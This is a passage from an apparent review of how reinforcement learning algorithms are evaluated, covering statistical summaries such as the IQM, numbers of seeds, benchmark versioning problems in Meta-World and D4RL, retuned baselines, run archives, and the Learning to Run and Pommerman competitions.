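The usual summary, the median across games, was especially unreliable. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that it needs 50 to 100 runs per game, far more than is feasible for most projects. Using few runs can also shift the median systematically. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the one with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead over DrQ. The shift varies between algorithms in size and direction, so it doesn't cancel out in a comparison.

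This is one reason they proposed the IQM. The median of the game averages depends on the scores of only one or two games, whereas the IQM uses half the runs, so it varies less. When the number of runs increased from three to 100, SPR's expected IQM changed by 0.006 and its expected median by 0.05.

In another test, they drew two sets of SPR runs and raised every score in one set by a fixed percentage. Using the median, it took 25 runs per game to detect a 25% increase and 100 to detect a 10% increase. Using the IQM, it took far fewer.

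They also recommend stratified bootstrap intervals. This method resamples the runs separately within each game, so that every game keeps the same number of runs, and then calculates the IQM across all of them. In a test with DER, these intervals had approximately the right coverage with ten runs per game but were too narrow with three. Ordinary bootstrap intervals for individual games were often too narrow even with 30 runs. The stratified method treats the 26 games as fixed, so a narrow interval is not evidence that the algorithm will do well on other games.

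Agarwal and colleagues found similar problems on other benchmarks. On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had been reported to improve on. On Procgen, a suite of 16 games with procedurally generated levels, they estimated that a run of UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of beating a run of PLR on a randomly chosen game, although UCB-DrAC had been reported as an improvement over PLR.

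Two algorithms can differ in performance even when their intervals overlap. SPR's lead over DER was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs, but more runs showed that it was real. When intervals overlap, Agarwal and colleagues calculate an interval for the difference between the two algorithms. They released their methods as a Python library, *rliable*.

### Failures that the IQM leaves out

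The IQM is less noisy because it excludes extreme scores, but those scores may include failures that matter. Suppose an algorithm scores 0.9 in 16 of 20 runs on one task and zero in the other four. The IQM excludes the five lowest and five highest scores, so it is 0.9. An algorithm that scores 0.85 in every run has a lower IQM but a higher mean (0.85 against 0.72). The second algorithm is the better choice for most people who can train only once.

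This is why Patterson and colleagues object to using the IQM on a single task. Jordan and colleagues likewise prefer the mean for finding algorithms that work reliably. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting more than the IQM, including performance profiles, which plot the share of runs that exceed each possible score, so a group of failed runs remains visible. The objection therefore applies mainly to papers that report the IQM alone.

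A confidence interval measures uncertainty about an average, so with enough runs it becomes very narrow even if individual agents vary widely. On a pendulum task in Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments, about 30% of PPO runs failed, and even a range of one standard deviation either side of the average did not include those failures. Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a share of the possible range of scores. Patterson and colleagues prefer tolerance intervals, which estimate the range that contains, say, 90% of all agents and become wider when there are few runs. The percentile range is easier to understand, but with five runs it gives little information about rare failures.

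An environment's limit on episode length can also hide failures. In Mountain Car, an agent loses a point at every step, so with a 200-step limit it can lose at most 200 points per episode. Patterson and colleagues found that short limits made an algorithm's average look better and its results much more consistent. A researcher who used those scores to calculate the number of runs would therefore underestimate the number needed with a longer limit.

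### A simulation with 37 million runs

In *Position*, Jordan and colleagues used small, fast environments to measure how reliable an entire benchmark is. They ran eight algorithms, including PPO and variants of Q-learning, on 14 tasks such as CartPole, Mountain Car and grid mazes. They ran each algorithm about 334,000 times on each task, or 37 million runs in all, and treated the results as the true distributions of scores. They then drew 1,000 simulated experiments from these distributions at each of six sizes, ranging from 10 to 1,000 seeds per algorithm and task.

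With 100 seeds, the 95% intervals for the algorithms' overall scores had an average width of about 0.150 when every task counted equally, and about 0.183 with the adversarial weights from the two-player game described earlier. The overall scores generally lie between 0 and 1, so two algorithms could differ by 0.1 and still have overlapping intervals.

With few seeds, the intervals were also unreliable. Jordan and colleagues wanted the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at the same time in 95% of experiments. The paper is inconsistent about how many seeds this took with equal weights, giving more than 100 in the main text but 50 in the caption of the relevant graph. Both are at least ten times the usual five. With adversarial weights, the caption gives a minimum of ten seeds, but only because the intervals were so wide that they rarely distinguished the algorithms.

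This seems to conflict with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that ten runs can be enough, but they checked the intervals of one algorithm at a time, whereas Jordan and colleagues required all eight to be correct together. *Position* also uses the algorithm specifications from the 2020 study by Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, which drew hyperparameters at random for each run. The resulting scores probably vary more than those of tuned algorithms, so a benchmark of tuned algorithms may need fewer runs.

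Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds when the leading ones had similar scores. Using more tasks generally reduced the uncertainty. Comparing fewer algorithms also helped, unless the remaining ones were close to the best. The right number of seeds is therefore hard to choose before seeing the results.

### When a reliable ranking costs too much

Jordan and colleagues conclude that rigorous benchmarking often requires a prohibitive amount of computation. They estimate that running typical experiments with enough seeds to be reliable would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computation. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs per game on the full Atari benchmark take more than 1,000 days on one graphics processor (GPU). At that rate, 100 runs per game would take about 55 years of GPU time for a single algorithm.

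Jordan and colleagues also object that a benchmark can show that an algorithm scored well but not why, so it gives other researchers little help in designing the next one. They want researchers to run experiments that explain how algorithms work, which they call scientific testing, alongside benchmarks.

They demonstrated this with two ways of encouraging exploration in a maze of four rooms. One gives the agent a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, and the other starts more episodes in places the agent has rarely visited. They measured how close the agent's value estimates came to the optimum across the whole maze, as well as which method earned more reward. The experiments showed two effects that a table of final scores would have missed. Changing the starting places improved behaviour over a larger area, and in another experiment, a very large bonus made the agent practically ignore the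 real reward until the bonus had faded.

These experiments still used 100 runs for each condition, which was practical only because the maze was small. For a system that researchers can train only once, Jordan and colleagues suggest pausing the training, briefly trying different exploration methods from the same point, and measuring the immediate effect of each. This works well for studying a mechanism, but it can't show how reliably the full algorithm would train if run again.

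Jordan and colleagues' argument is strongest for papers that introduce a new idea, where the explanation may be more useful than a small lead. It is weaker for someone choosing an algorithm for a product, who needs to know which one performs best. They would still keep benchmarks as a check that an idea works outside a carefully controlled experiment, but they ask researchers to make weaker claims about rankings.

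### Faster environments and shared runs

One response to the objection that more runs take too much computing time is to make each run much faster. Researchers have rewritten many environments in JAX, a Python library that can run both the simulation and the learning algorithm on a GPU. According to *Craftax* (2024), which introduces one such environment, the physics simulator Brax arguably started this trend in 2021.

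*JaxMARL* (2023), a collection of multi-agent tasks, reports training 12,500 times faster on one simple task by running many seeds in parallel. A typical training run in *Assistax* (2025), a benchmark for robots that assist people, takes about 20 minutes, compared with about 8.3 hours for an equivalent run in an older benchmark, although differences in the training software account for part of the gap. At these speeds, 100 runs done one after another would take about 33 hours instead of 35 days. *Assistax* reports results from 16 seeds, the number that the power formula gives for a difference of one standard deviation.

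Researchers can also use the extra speed for tuning, which often changes scores more than the choice of seed does. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes running many seeds and hyperparameter settings together, with thousands of environments on one GPU.

Faster software does not guarantee more runs. *JAXtari* (2026), a fast JAX version of Atari games, still uses three seeds per agent. Its main learning curves took 180 GPU hours, so 16 seeds would have taken about 960. Many tasks, such as those on physical robots, cannot benefit from a faster simulator. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that more computing power will solve the problem of too few runs on future benchmarks, since researchers already struggle to run enough experiments on 40-year-old games.

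Researchers can also share their runs. Agarwal and colleagues published the individual scores from their Atari 100k experiments, which had taken 2,400 to 3,600 GPU days. If a new algorithm differs from a baseline by one standard deviation on a task, and the baseline already has 100 public runs, a team needs about nine runs of the new algorithm according to the power formula. Without the shared data, the team would need 32 runs, 16 of each algorithm. Shared runs can be used this way only if the new runs use the same version of the environment and the same evaluation protocol.

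### Fewer and better-chosen comparisons

Each additional comparison raises the probability of a false positive. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one is about 23%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the five needs p below 0.01. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation then takes about 24 runs per algorithm instead of 16.

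Patterson and colleagues recommend asking narrower questions. Someone who invents a better way to store past experience could add it to DQN and to one other algorithm, then compare each modified version with its original. This takes two comparisons, whereas comparing every pair of the four versions takes six. It also tests the new idea more directly, because the rest of each algorithm stays the same.

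They also recommend paired comparisons. If two algorithms face the same start states and random events, the effect of a difficult start partly cancels out when their scores are subtracted. A correlation of 0.5 between the paired scores would halve the number of runs needed. Using separate random seeds for the agent and the environment helps keep these conditions the same. With a shared seed, a larger neural network uses more random numbers during initialisation, so the two agents begin in different states.

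Pairing may help less with large neural networks. Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice with the same 100 seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores, because GPU calculations are not fully repeatable. Scores from two different algorithms run with the same seeds are therefore unlikely to correlate much either.

Another way to save runs is to stop once the answer is clear. Checking after every few runs and stopping when p falls below 0.05 would produce too many false positives. Mathieu and colleagues designed AdaStop, a test that accounts for these repeated checks. A researcher might begin with five runs per algorithm and add five at a time until the test detects a difference or the runs reach a set limit. For small samples, the test's guarantee covers only whether two algorithms' score distributions differ, not whether one has a higher average.

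In the AdaStop example, which had a limit of 30 runs, five runs were enough to separate SAC from PPO on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, ten were enough to separate SAC from DDPG and TRPO, but the test reached the limit without finding a difference between SAC and PPO. AdaStop reports such pairs as performing equally. That conclusion is too strong, because in Colas and colleagues' simulations, tests with 30 runs per algorithm missed a difference of half a standard deviation about half the time.

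## What the published record shows about comparability

The simulated five-run comparisons had one advantage over many published ones, because both groups of runs used the same environment, rewards and scoring rules. These may differ when authors copy a baseline's score from an earlier paper. Researchers have rechecked several well-known comparisons and found scores from different versions of a task in the same table, or a baseline tuned for a different test.

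### Meta-World's rewritten rewards

Meta-World has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a drawer or moving an object to a goal. Researchers train a single agent on ten tasks (MT10) or all 50 (MT50) and report its average success rate. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) describe how a new set of reward functions, V2, overwrote the original set, V1, without clear versioning. Later papers compared scores obtained with V1 to scores obtained with V2.

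The scores themselves gave no hint of the change. Success depends on whether the arm completes the task, whichever reward the agent learned from, so every paper reported the same measure on tasks with the same names. The MT10 success rates, in per cent, were:

| Algorithm | Published | Rewards behind the published score | Rerun with V1 | Rerun with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SM | 71.8 | V1 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
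| PaCo | 85.4 | V2 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | V2 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

MOORE, PaCo and SM all share parts of a neural network between tasks but divide it up differently. The published scores come from the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE, in a table that mixes V1 and V2 rewards and places MOORE first, PaCo second and SM last. When McLean and colleagues ran all three with V2 rewards and ten seeds each, SM came first, MOORE was close behind, and PaCo was last. The order was the same with V1 rewards.

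MOORE's published score on MT10 was 16.9 points higher than SM's, but in the V2 rerun it was 1.7 points lower. Most of that change, 13.1 points, comes from SM scoring higher with V2 rewards. The other 5.5 points come from MOORE scoring below its published result, which the change of rewards can't explain because both MOORE figures used V2. A gap of 1.7 points is weak evidence that SM is the better algorithm, but the rerun did not reproduce MOORE's large lead.

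*Meta-World+* reports some of these numbers inconsistently. A second table lists PaCo's published MT10 score as 71.6, which would put it level with SM before any rerun. On MT50, one table lists MOORE's score in the V2 rerun as 65.3, just behind SM's 65.8, and the other lists it as 72.0, six points ahead. Neither discrepancy affects SM's increase from 71.4 to 84.9, which is the clearest evidence that the rewards matter.

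The size of the rewards probably explains part of the effect. All three algorithms build on SAC, which learns to estimate the value of each action. In V1, the reward for picking up an object and placing it at a goal starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per step. V2 rewards stay between 0 and 10. With γ = 0.99, earning the top reward at every step is worth about 120,000 on this V1 task and 1,000 in V2.

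If one network has to learn a value of 120,000 for one task and 1,000 for another, and each estimate is 10% too low, the errors are 12,000 and 100. Because training reduces squared errors, the first task counts 14,400 times as much as the second, and the network mostly learns the first.

McLean and colleagues found that a multi-task version of SAC had a much lower estimation error and succeeded more often with V2 rewards than with V1 rewards. The lower error is weak evidence by itself, since smaller rewards produce smaller squared errors even if the estimates are no more accurate in relative terms. The two sets of rewards also differ in more than scale. For some tasks, an agent could learn to maximise its V1 reward and still rarely succeed. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of rewards matters, but not how much of the effect comes from their scale.

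No simple correction can convert V1 scores into V2 scores, because changing the rewards affects algorithms differently. On MT10, SM gained 13.5 points from the switch and PaCo gained 47.4. McLean and colleagues also tested meta-learning, in which an agent trains on some tasks and then must adapt quickly to five new ones. The MAML algorithm did about equally well with either set of rewards, but RL² did much worse with V1, probably because it takes the raw rewards as an input.

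Some researchers had already noticed that Meta-World had changed. *Learning to Modulate pre-trained Models in RL* (2023) notes that each observation had also grown from 9 numbers to 39. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Based on Self-Supervised Task Representation Learning* (2023) tested its method on both versions of the benchmark, but copied its baselines' scores from earlier work because its authors could not reproduce them.

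McLean and colleagues released a version of Meta-World that contains both existing sets of rewards, rather than writing a third, and lets users choose between them. They also adapted it to Gymnasium and its registry of versions. A researcher can now test a new algorithm with the same rewards as an older paper. Authors still need to report which set they used, since the example code creates a task called `reach-v3` without specifying V1 or V2 rewards.

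Some old results may be impossible to reproduce. PCGrad, an algorithm for reducing conflicts between tasks during training, had published success rates of 90% on MT10 and 70% on MT50. When McLean and colleagues reran it, they got 70.5% and 45.8%, similar to what another group had found. They suspect that the original experiments used an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available.

### SimPLe and a retuned Rainbow

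A comparison on the same version of a task is still unfair if one algorithm has unsuitable settings. Kaiser and colleagues reported that SimPLe, which trains in a simulated copy of each game, learned far faster than Rainbow on Atari 100k. In more than half of the 26 games, Rainbow needed at least twice as much real play to match SimPLe's score, and in Freeway it needed more than ten times as much. The team had tuned Rainbow for a million steps of play, but the test allowed only 100,000.

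van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, adjusted Rainbow for the shorter test. They made three changes:

| Setting | Original Rainbow | Adjusted Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Update the network | Every 4 steps | Every step |
| Start learning | After 20,000 steps | After 1,600 steps |
| Rewards counted before bootstrapping | 3 | 20 |

In 100,000 steps, Rainbow's original settings allow about 20,000 updates and the adjusted ones about 98,000. With five seeds per game, the adjusted Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and exceeded it by about 25% after 100,000. It did better than SimPLe in 17 of the 26 games. It also needed less computation, because it learned from 3.2 million stored transitions, while SimPLe had to generate 15.2 million simulated ones. Later Atari 100k papers used this version of Rainbow, called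 DER, as a baseline.

In *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, Kielak (2020) gave Rainbow eight updates per step, 32 times the usual rate. This version, later known as OTR, beat SimPLe in 13 games and lost in the other 13, but its median score was more than ten percentage points higher. In Freeway, where SimPLe had shown its largest advantage, OTR scored 25.0, SimPLe 16.7, and Kaiser and colleagues' tuned Rainbow 0.1. OTR finished training within a day, while SimPLe took more than three weeks.

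Kielak concludes that SimPLe's apparent efficiency came from its many extra updates rather than its model of the game. The results are consistent with this, but they only show that extra updates can produce similar scores without a model. To find out what caused SimPLe's own scores, someone would have to run it with fewer updates.

Kielak found a similar problem with EBU, a method that works backwards through stored episodes. EBU had beaten standard DQN in 20 of 25 games, but it beat a DQN with more frequent updates in only 14.

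In a later version of their paper, Kaiser and colleagues acknowledged that Rainbow could do much better on the short test. They also noted that van Hasselt and colleagues had compared Rainbow with SimPLe's results from the first preprint, and that those results had since been improved. Against the improved results, each of the two retuned versions of Rainbow wins 13 games and loses 13. SimPLe's large advantage in learning speed has therefore disappeared, but these counts don't show that it learns more slowly than Rainbow.

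### Three versions of the D4RL datasets

Offline learning has the same problem with dataset versions. D4RL is the most widely used collection, and its simulated-robot data comes in versions v0, v1 and v2. According to *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022), most papers used v0, though they did not always state this clearly. The paper that introduced Decision Transformer appears to have used v2 for its own algorithm while citing other papers' scores from v0.

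*Transformer in Transformer as Backbone for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the scores of CQL, a popular offline algorithm, as one example of results that are compared despite coming from different data. If Decision Transformer scores higher than CQL in such a table, it may be the better algorithm or it may have learned from better data. The reported ranking could still be correct, but those scores aren't enough to confirm it. The paper avoids the problem by adding its network design to each algorithm and comparing the result only with the original algorithm on the same data.

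Authors copy scores because rerunning every competitor takes a lot of work and computing power. Rerunning them on D4RL has also become harder over time. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) still describes D4RL as the default offline benchmark, but D4RL's datasets depend on old, unmaintained versions of Gym and mujoco-py. D4RL also did not store the settings that generated the data.

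Younis and colleagues used current software to generate new data for D4RL's maze, robot-hand, kitchen and grid tasks. Each new dataset records the wrappers, seeds and software versions, so researchers can regenerate it with a public script. The new data differs from the original because the simulators and environments have changed.

Scores from Minari, the new collection, can also be confused with older D4RL scores. Minari's own datasets for simulated walking robots normalise scores using an expert's average return as the upper reference. Its experts earn 1.34 times as much reward as D4RL's on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times as much on Walker2d. If we treat the lower reference as zero, a return that scores 100 in D4RL would score about 75 in Minari on HalfCheetah and 67 on Walker2d. A new algorithm with a Minari score of 90 on Walker2d would therefore look worse than an old one with a D4RL score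 of 100, even though it earned about a third more reward.

Version numbers alone won't prevent this kind of mistake, since both the original D4RL and Minari's regenerated collection have datasets labelled v2. Authors also need to name the collection.

### What the surveys count

These cases show that published comparisons can be misleading, but not how often this happens. Researchers usually recheck a result because it is prominent or looks suspicious, so the errors they find are not a random sample. Surveys cover many more papers, but they mainly record what authors did and reported, without rerunning the experiments.

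Jordan and colleagues found 188 papers at NeurIPS 2022 with "reinforcement learning" in the title or keywords, and excluded 44 that were mainly theoretical. Of the remaining 144 papers, 131 (91%) compared the performance of different methods. Experiments in 73 papers changed an algorithm's settings or components to measure their effect. Only 51 (35%) had experiments designed to explain how an algorithm worked.

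Many papers had more than one type of experiment, but at least 80 compared performance without an explanatory experiment, and at most 13 did the reverse. Performance comparisons are therefore a major part of the evidence for new algorithms. The survey doesn't show how reliable those comparisons were, because a comparison with three seeds and copied baselines counts the same as one with 100 seeds and carefully tuned baselines.

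In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) examined the evaluation methods in 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 on cooperative multi-agent learning, in which several agents work towards a shared reward. A third of the papers gave no measure of uncertainty. Many did not state how often agents were tested during training or over how many episodes. Ablation studies, which remove parts of an algorithm to see which ones matter, had become more common, but about 40% of the papers from 2021 had none.

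The most popular algorithm in the survey was QMIX, and one of the most popular benchmarks was SMAC, a set of small battles from the game StarCraft II. Papers reported very different results for QMIX on the same SMAC maps. On the MMM2 map, differences in software version and training length explained some of the variation. But results differed even between papers that matched on these and every other reported detail. The remaining differences probably come from details the papers left out, or from chance when there were few runs.

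Authors also choose which of SMAC's 23 maps to use. Gorsane and colleagues tested how much this could matter by reanalysing the benchmark's original results, which covered four algorithms on 14 maps with five runs each. Across all 14 maps, QMIX outperformed VDN, an older algorithm. On a subset of two easy, two medium and two hard maps, the two performed about equally well and VDN learned faster.

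There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14, so it isn't surprising that at least one choice removes QMIX's lead. A real difference is also harder to detect with fewer maps. The reanalysis shows that an author could hide QMIX's lead by choosing maps after seeing the results, but it doesn't show that anyone did.

SMAC may also have become too easy to reveal differences between good algorithms. By 2021, the best reported win rates on most of the 14 popular maps were at or near 100%. Gorsane and colleagues raise the possibility that researchers have overfitted their algorithms to these maps. High win rates alone can't show whether this happened, because algorithms that had improved in general would also win more often. Testing the algorithms on new maps would help distinguish the two explanations.

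The same difficulty affects any attempt to find causes in published results. If papers with few seeds report larger improvements than papers with many, chance may have inflated their results, but those papers may also be older, use easier tasks or compare their algorithms with weaker baselines. Controlled experiments such as JumpStart can separate these explanations. Surveys of published papers also miss experiments that authors abandoned because the new algorithm performed worse.

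### A protocol for multi-agent research

Gorsane and colleagues proposed a standard protocol for cooperative multi-agent papers. They based some of its defaults on common practice in the survey and others on the recommendations of Agarwal and colleagues:

| Part of the evaluation | Default |
|---|---|
| Length of training | 2 million steps for off-policy algorithms, 20 million for on-policy ones |
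| Training runs | 10 per algorithm and task |
| Tests during training | 32 episodes every 10,000 steps |
| Final test | 320 episodes with the best policy found during training |
| Measures | Return, plus the benchmark's own measure, such as win rate |
| Summary across tasks | IQM with 95% stratified bootstrap intervals |

Off-policy algorithms can learn from old experience, whereas on-policy ones need experience from the current policy. Gorsane and colleagues therefore allow on-policy algorithms ten times as many steps. They argue that this often takes little extra time with a modern simulator. The rule is reasonable when simulated data is quick to generate, but not for comparing algorithms meant for a physical robot.

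The final test is needed because an off-policy run has about 200 regular tests, and the highest of those scores is probably partly luck.

In their protocol, Gorsane and colleagues also ask authors to give every baseline the same computing budget for tuning and to publish their code, hyperparameters and raw results. They want each benchmark's designers to specify a minimum set of tasks, so that authors can't choose only the maps that suit their algorithm.

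The protocol makes summary scores harder to compare between papers because it rescales the returns on each task so that the worst algorithm in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. If three algorithms earn 10, 15 and 20, the middle one scores 0.5. If a fourth algorithm that earns 0 joins the comparison, the same return of 15 scores 0.75. Two papers could therefore follow the protocol exactly and still give the same algorithm different normalised scores. Publishing the raw results solves this, because readers can combine the data and rescale it themselves.

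The survey ends in the year the protocol appeared, so it can't show how many researchers adopted the protocol. The statistical methods the protocol took from Agarwal and colleagues have had mixed uptake elsewhere in reinforcement learning. McLean and colleagues used ten seeds and the IQM for their Meta-World experiments, but the baseline scores that Younis and colleagues published with Minari are averages over three seeds, using the best checkpoint from each run.

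### Archives of individual runs

Gorsane and colleagues could reanalyse the SMAC experiments because SMAC's developers had published the results of every run. Most researchers share much less. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) reviewed well-known papers and software libraries and found that many provided only summary scores or graphs. Dopamine and Sample Factory were among the few libraries with detailed public data.

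Graphs are hard to compare across papers because authors draw them differently. Most learning curves have a shaded band to show the variation between runs. In some papers the band represents one standard deviation either side of the average, in others half a standard deviation, the full range of scores or a 95% confidence interval, and some papers don't explain it. If the standard deviation is 400 points, the first method gives a band 800 points high and the second a band 400 points high. Some authors also smooth their curves without describing how, which hides variation and makes it hard to recover the original scores.

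Open RL Benchmark is a public archive of about 25,000 training runs, which took more than eight years of computing time. It covers many common algorithms and environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. The archive records each run's learning curve, hyperparameters, seed, software versions and the command that started it. For runs from the CleanRL library, a tool can generate the commands to repeat the experiment. Researchers can also examine individual failed runs, which an average would hide.

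Huang and colleagues used the archive to study how PPO estimates the value of a state. They replaced PPO's usual bootstrapping with a method that uses only observed rewards. The archive already had results for standard PPO, along with the exact code and commands behind them, so they only had to run the modified version. Over 15 environments with three new runs each, the modified version did worse on Atari games and about as well elsewhere. Three runs are too few to detect small differences in a single environment.

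Huang and colleagues hope that researchers will rely more on stored runs and repeat fewer baselines, while McLean and colleagues recommend that researchers run their own baselines rather than copy published numbers. These positions are closer than they seem, because a stored run contains much more information than a number in a table. A researcher can check the run's software version and settings before deciding whether it is a fair comparison.

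Researchers could have spotted the Meta-World mismatch if an archive had recorded the software versions, but someone would still have needed to rerun SM to get its score with V2 rewards. Rerunning baselines can take a lot of computing time. In *Meta-World+*, a run took about six hours on MT10 and 25 hours on MT50 with a powerful GPU. Ten seeds of one algorithm on MT50 would therefore take about 250 hours if run one after another. Reusing stored runs avoids this work, but makes sense only when the task and settings match.

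The archive contains runs from different libraries, which may use different names for the same measurement or evaluate agents in different ways, so two curves labelled as returns are not always comparable. The archive has no version history for its runs, and anyone can add more, so two researchers who download "PPO on Breakout" a year apart could get different sets of runs. A paper that uses the archive should list the identifier of each run it included.

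## Competitions that score the finished agent: Learning to Run and Pommerman

A researcher who reruns old baselines has to track down the right rewards, datasets and software versions. Competition organisers avoid this work by testing every entry with the same software under the same rules. Learning to Run (2017) and Pommerman (2018) both resembled Ahmed and colleagues' evaluation pipeline, because the organisers tested agents that entrants had already trained. The results rank the finished agents, but it is much harder to tell what they imply about the algorithms used to train those agents.

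### A runner with 18 muscles

*Learning to Run challenge* (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest to make a simulated human body run as far as possible in ten seconds. The body has 18 muscles, nine in each leg. Every hundredth of a second, the agent receives 41 numbers, including joint angles, the speeds of body parts, and the position and size of the next obstacle. It returns a number between 0 and 1 for each muscle. Muscles take time to respond, so the agent has to send a signal before it needs the force. The obstacles are soft balls fixed to the ground, and the simulator can also weaken a muscle that swings the leg forward.

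An episode lasts 1,000 steps unless the runner falls, which the rules define as the pelvis dropping below 0.65 metres. The score is

score = X(T) − λ ∫ √L(t) dt, with the integral taken from 0 to T

where T is the time at which the episode ends, X(T) is the distance the pelvis has travelled in metres, and L(t) is the sum of the squared ligament forces at time t. Ligaments resist when a joint bends too far, so the organisers added the second term to discourage movements that would injure a person.

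Kidziński and colleagues set λ to 10⁻⁷ and admit that an early mistake made it far smaller than they intended. The strongest muscle in the model can exert about 9,600 newtons. If √L stayed at that level for the full ten seconds, the penalty would be 10⁻⁷ × 9,600 × 10, or about 0.01 metres. An agent could therefore strain its joints severely and lose only about a centimetre from a run of more than 40 metres.

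The error affected everyone equally, so it did not make the comparison of distances unfair. But the contest was also supposed to produce realistic movement, which the score barely measured. Kidziński and colleagues later compared the agents' joint angles with recordings of 20 people running at 4 metres per second. The agents pushed off and lifted their legs at roughly the right points in the stride, but their hips moved through too large a range and their knees were too bent when the foot landed. The hip movement may come from the simplified body, which cannot swing its legs sideways. A stronger ligament penalty might also have changed how the agents ran, and the joint-angle comparison cannot separate these explanations.

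### From a public leaderboard to sealed containers

The contest had two stages. In the Open Stage, entrants ran their agents on their own computers and connected to the organisers' server, which sent each observation and received 18 muscle signals in reply. Entrants could not weaken gravity or remove an obstacle, and they did not know the seeds.

Every entry ran on the same three seeds, though, so a team could adapt to those three courses by submitting repeatedly. Kidziński and colleagues give the daily limit as five submissions in one place and one in another. The contest lasted 150 days, so even the lower limit would have allowed a team more than 100 submissions, but the average team made only about five in total.

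The Play-off Stage protected better against evaluation overfitting. Teams with at least 15 points in the Open Stage packed their agents into containers, and the organisers ran each container ten times on courses that no entrant had seen. Each team could submit only three times. The organisers could also choose the difficulty after watching the Open Stage, and used ten balls per course instead of three. They worried that the work of building a container would put people off, but all the top ten teams took part.

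The contest attracted 442 teams and 2,154 submissions. Scores ranged from −0.81 to 45.97, and the organisers' baseline scored 20.08.

Kidziński and colleagues concluded that ten runs were enough to identify the winner, because each of the top three agents scored consistently from run to run. Later measurements by NNAISENSE, the company that won, suggest some caution about small gaps. It tested three versions of its controller for 4,000 episodes each:

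| Version | Average score, all episodes | Average score without a fall | Episodes with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 43.53 | 46.01 | 8.75% |
| Plain | 43.23 | 46.06 | 9.98% |
| Robust | 41.52 | 43.92 | 8.20% |

The best contest score, 45.97, is about what the noisy and plain versions score when they never fall. An agent with an 8.75% risk of falling in each episode has a 40% chance of finishing ten random courses without a fall. A single fall would lower its ten-run average by about 2.8 points, so it could reverse the order of two agents that differ by two points, although ten runs can still separate agents that differ by ten.

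Extra attempts also inflate scores. NNAISENSE calculated that if the noisy version ran five sets of ten episodes and kept the best set, it would score 45.91, more than two points above its true average.

### What the ranking says about DDPG

Kidziński and colleagues report that six of the nine top teams that described their methods built on DDPG, and the other three used PPO. DDPG's majority has several possible explanations besides its being the better algorithm for controlling muscles.

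DDPG was easy to start with, because the organisers' tutorial included working code for it and for TRPO. The results page, AIcrowd's *NIPS 2017*, also gives a special mention to an entrant, Qin Yongliang, who published code and introductory blog posts to help others. Many entries were therefore probably not independent attempts. Kidziński and colleagues add that the simulator was slow, which would have attracted teams to algorithms that need less data.

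It is also unknown how many of the 442 teams used DDPG. In a survey after the contest, five of ten respondents had used it and two had used PPO. The respondents' average score was 17.4, below the baseline. If half of a fairly weak group used DDPG, it isn't surprising that six of nine strong teams did too.

The winner, NNAISENSE, seems to have used PPO, judging by the settings in its published training commands. *Our NIPS 2017 Learning to Run approach* (Stelmaszczyk, 2017) describes how the team that came 22nd also used PPO, training for a couple of days on 80 processor cores with hand-prepared observations and "a bit of reward hacking". NNAISENSE needed at least a couple of weeks on a machine with 128 processors. This difference in computation may explain more of the gap in their rankings than any difference in the algorithm.

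Most top teams also changed the learning problem. *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (2018), which collects eight teams' accounts, describes several changes that many of them shared, including frame skipping (as on Atari) and reward shaping. Reward shaping adds extra rewards during training, for example for staying upright. Some teams used the body's symmetry, so that experience with the left leg could help train the right.

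These changes had very large effects. One team tested DDPG with different combinations of additions, and the scores ranged from 0.39 to 38.46, most of the distance between the worst and best entries in the contest. Another team got better results with PPO.

Some teams also reduced the simulator's numerical precision to make it faster, so their agents trained in a slightly different environment from the one the organisers tested them in. This was a sensible way to win, and an agent that failed to adapt would score lower in the test. But it meant that two teams using DDPG could have trained with different rewards, action lengths and physics.

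The winning result would also be hard to repeat. NNAISENSE ran the first phase of training several times, watched the resulting runners, and picked the most promising one to train further. It later lost the original seeds. As in any test of finished agents, the score does not reflect the runs that NNAISENSE discarded.

Comparing DDPG with PPO would require training each algorithm many times with the same shaped rewards, simulator and tuning budget. The contest is much better evidence for Kidziński and colleagues' broader claim that deep reinforcement learning can find running movements for a body driven by muscles, because one good controller is enough to establish it.

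### Bombs, walls and a 100-millisecond limit

In Learning to Run, each agent ran alone. Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues (2018) created *Pommerman* as a shared benchmark for games with more than two players, and based it on the console game Bomberman. Four agents start in the corners of an 11-by-11 board. On each turn, an agent can stay still, move in one of four directions or lay a bomb. The bomb explodes ten turns later and sends flames along its row and column. The flames destroy wooden walls and kill any agent within range, including the one that laid the bomb. Half of the wooden walls hide power-ups, which give an agent more bombs, longer flames or the ability to kick bombs.

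In the free-for-all version, each agent plays for itself and sees the whole board. In the team version, agents in opposite corners are partners, and each agent sees only the squares around it. A team loses when both its members are dead. In another variant, partners can exchange short messages, but the 2018 team contest did not allow them. The game is a tie if both sides have survivors after 800 turns.

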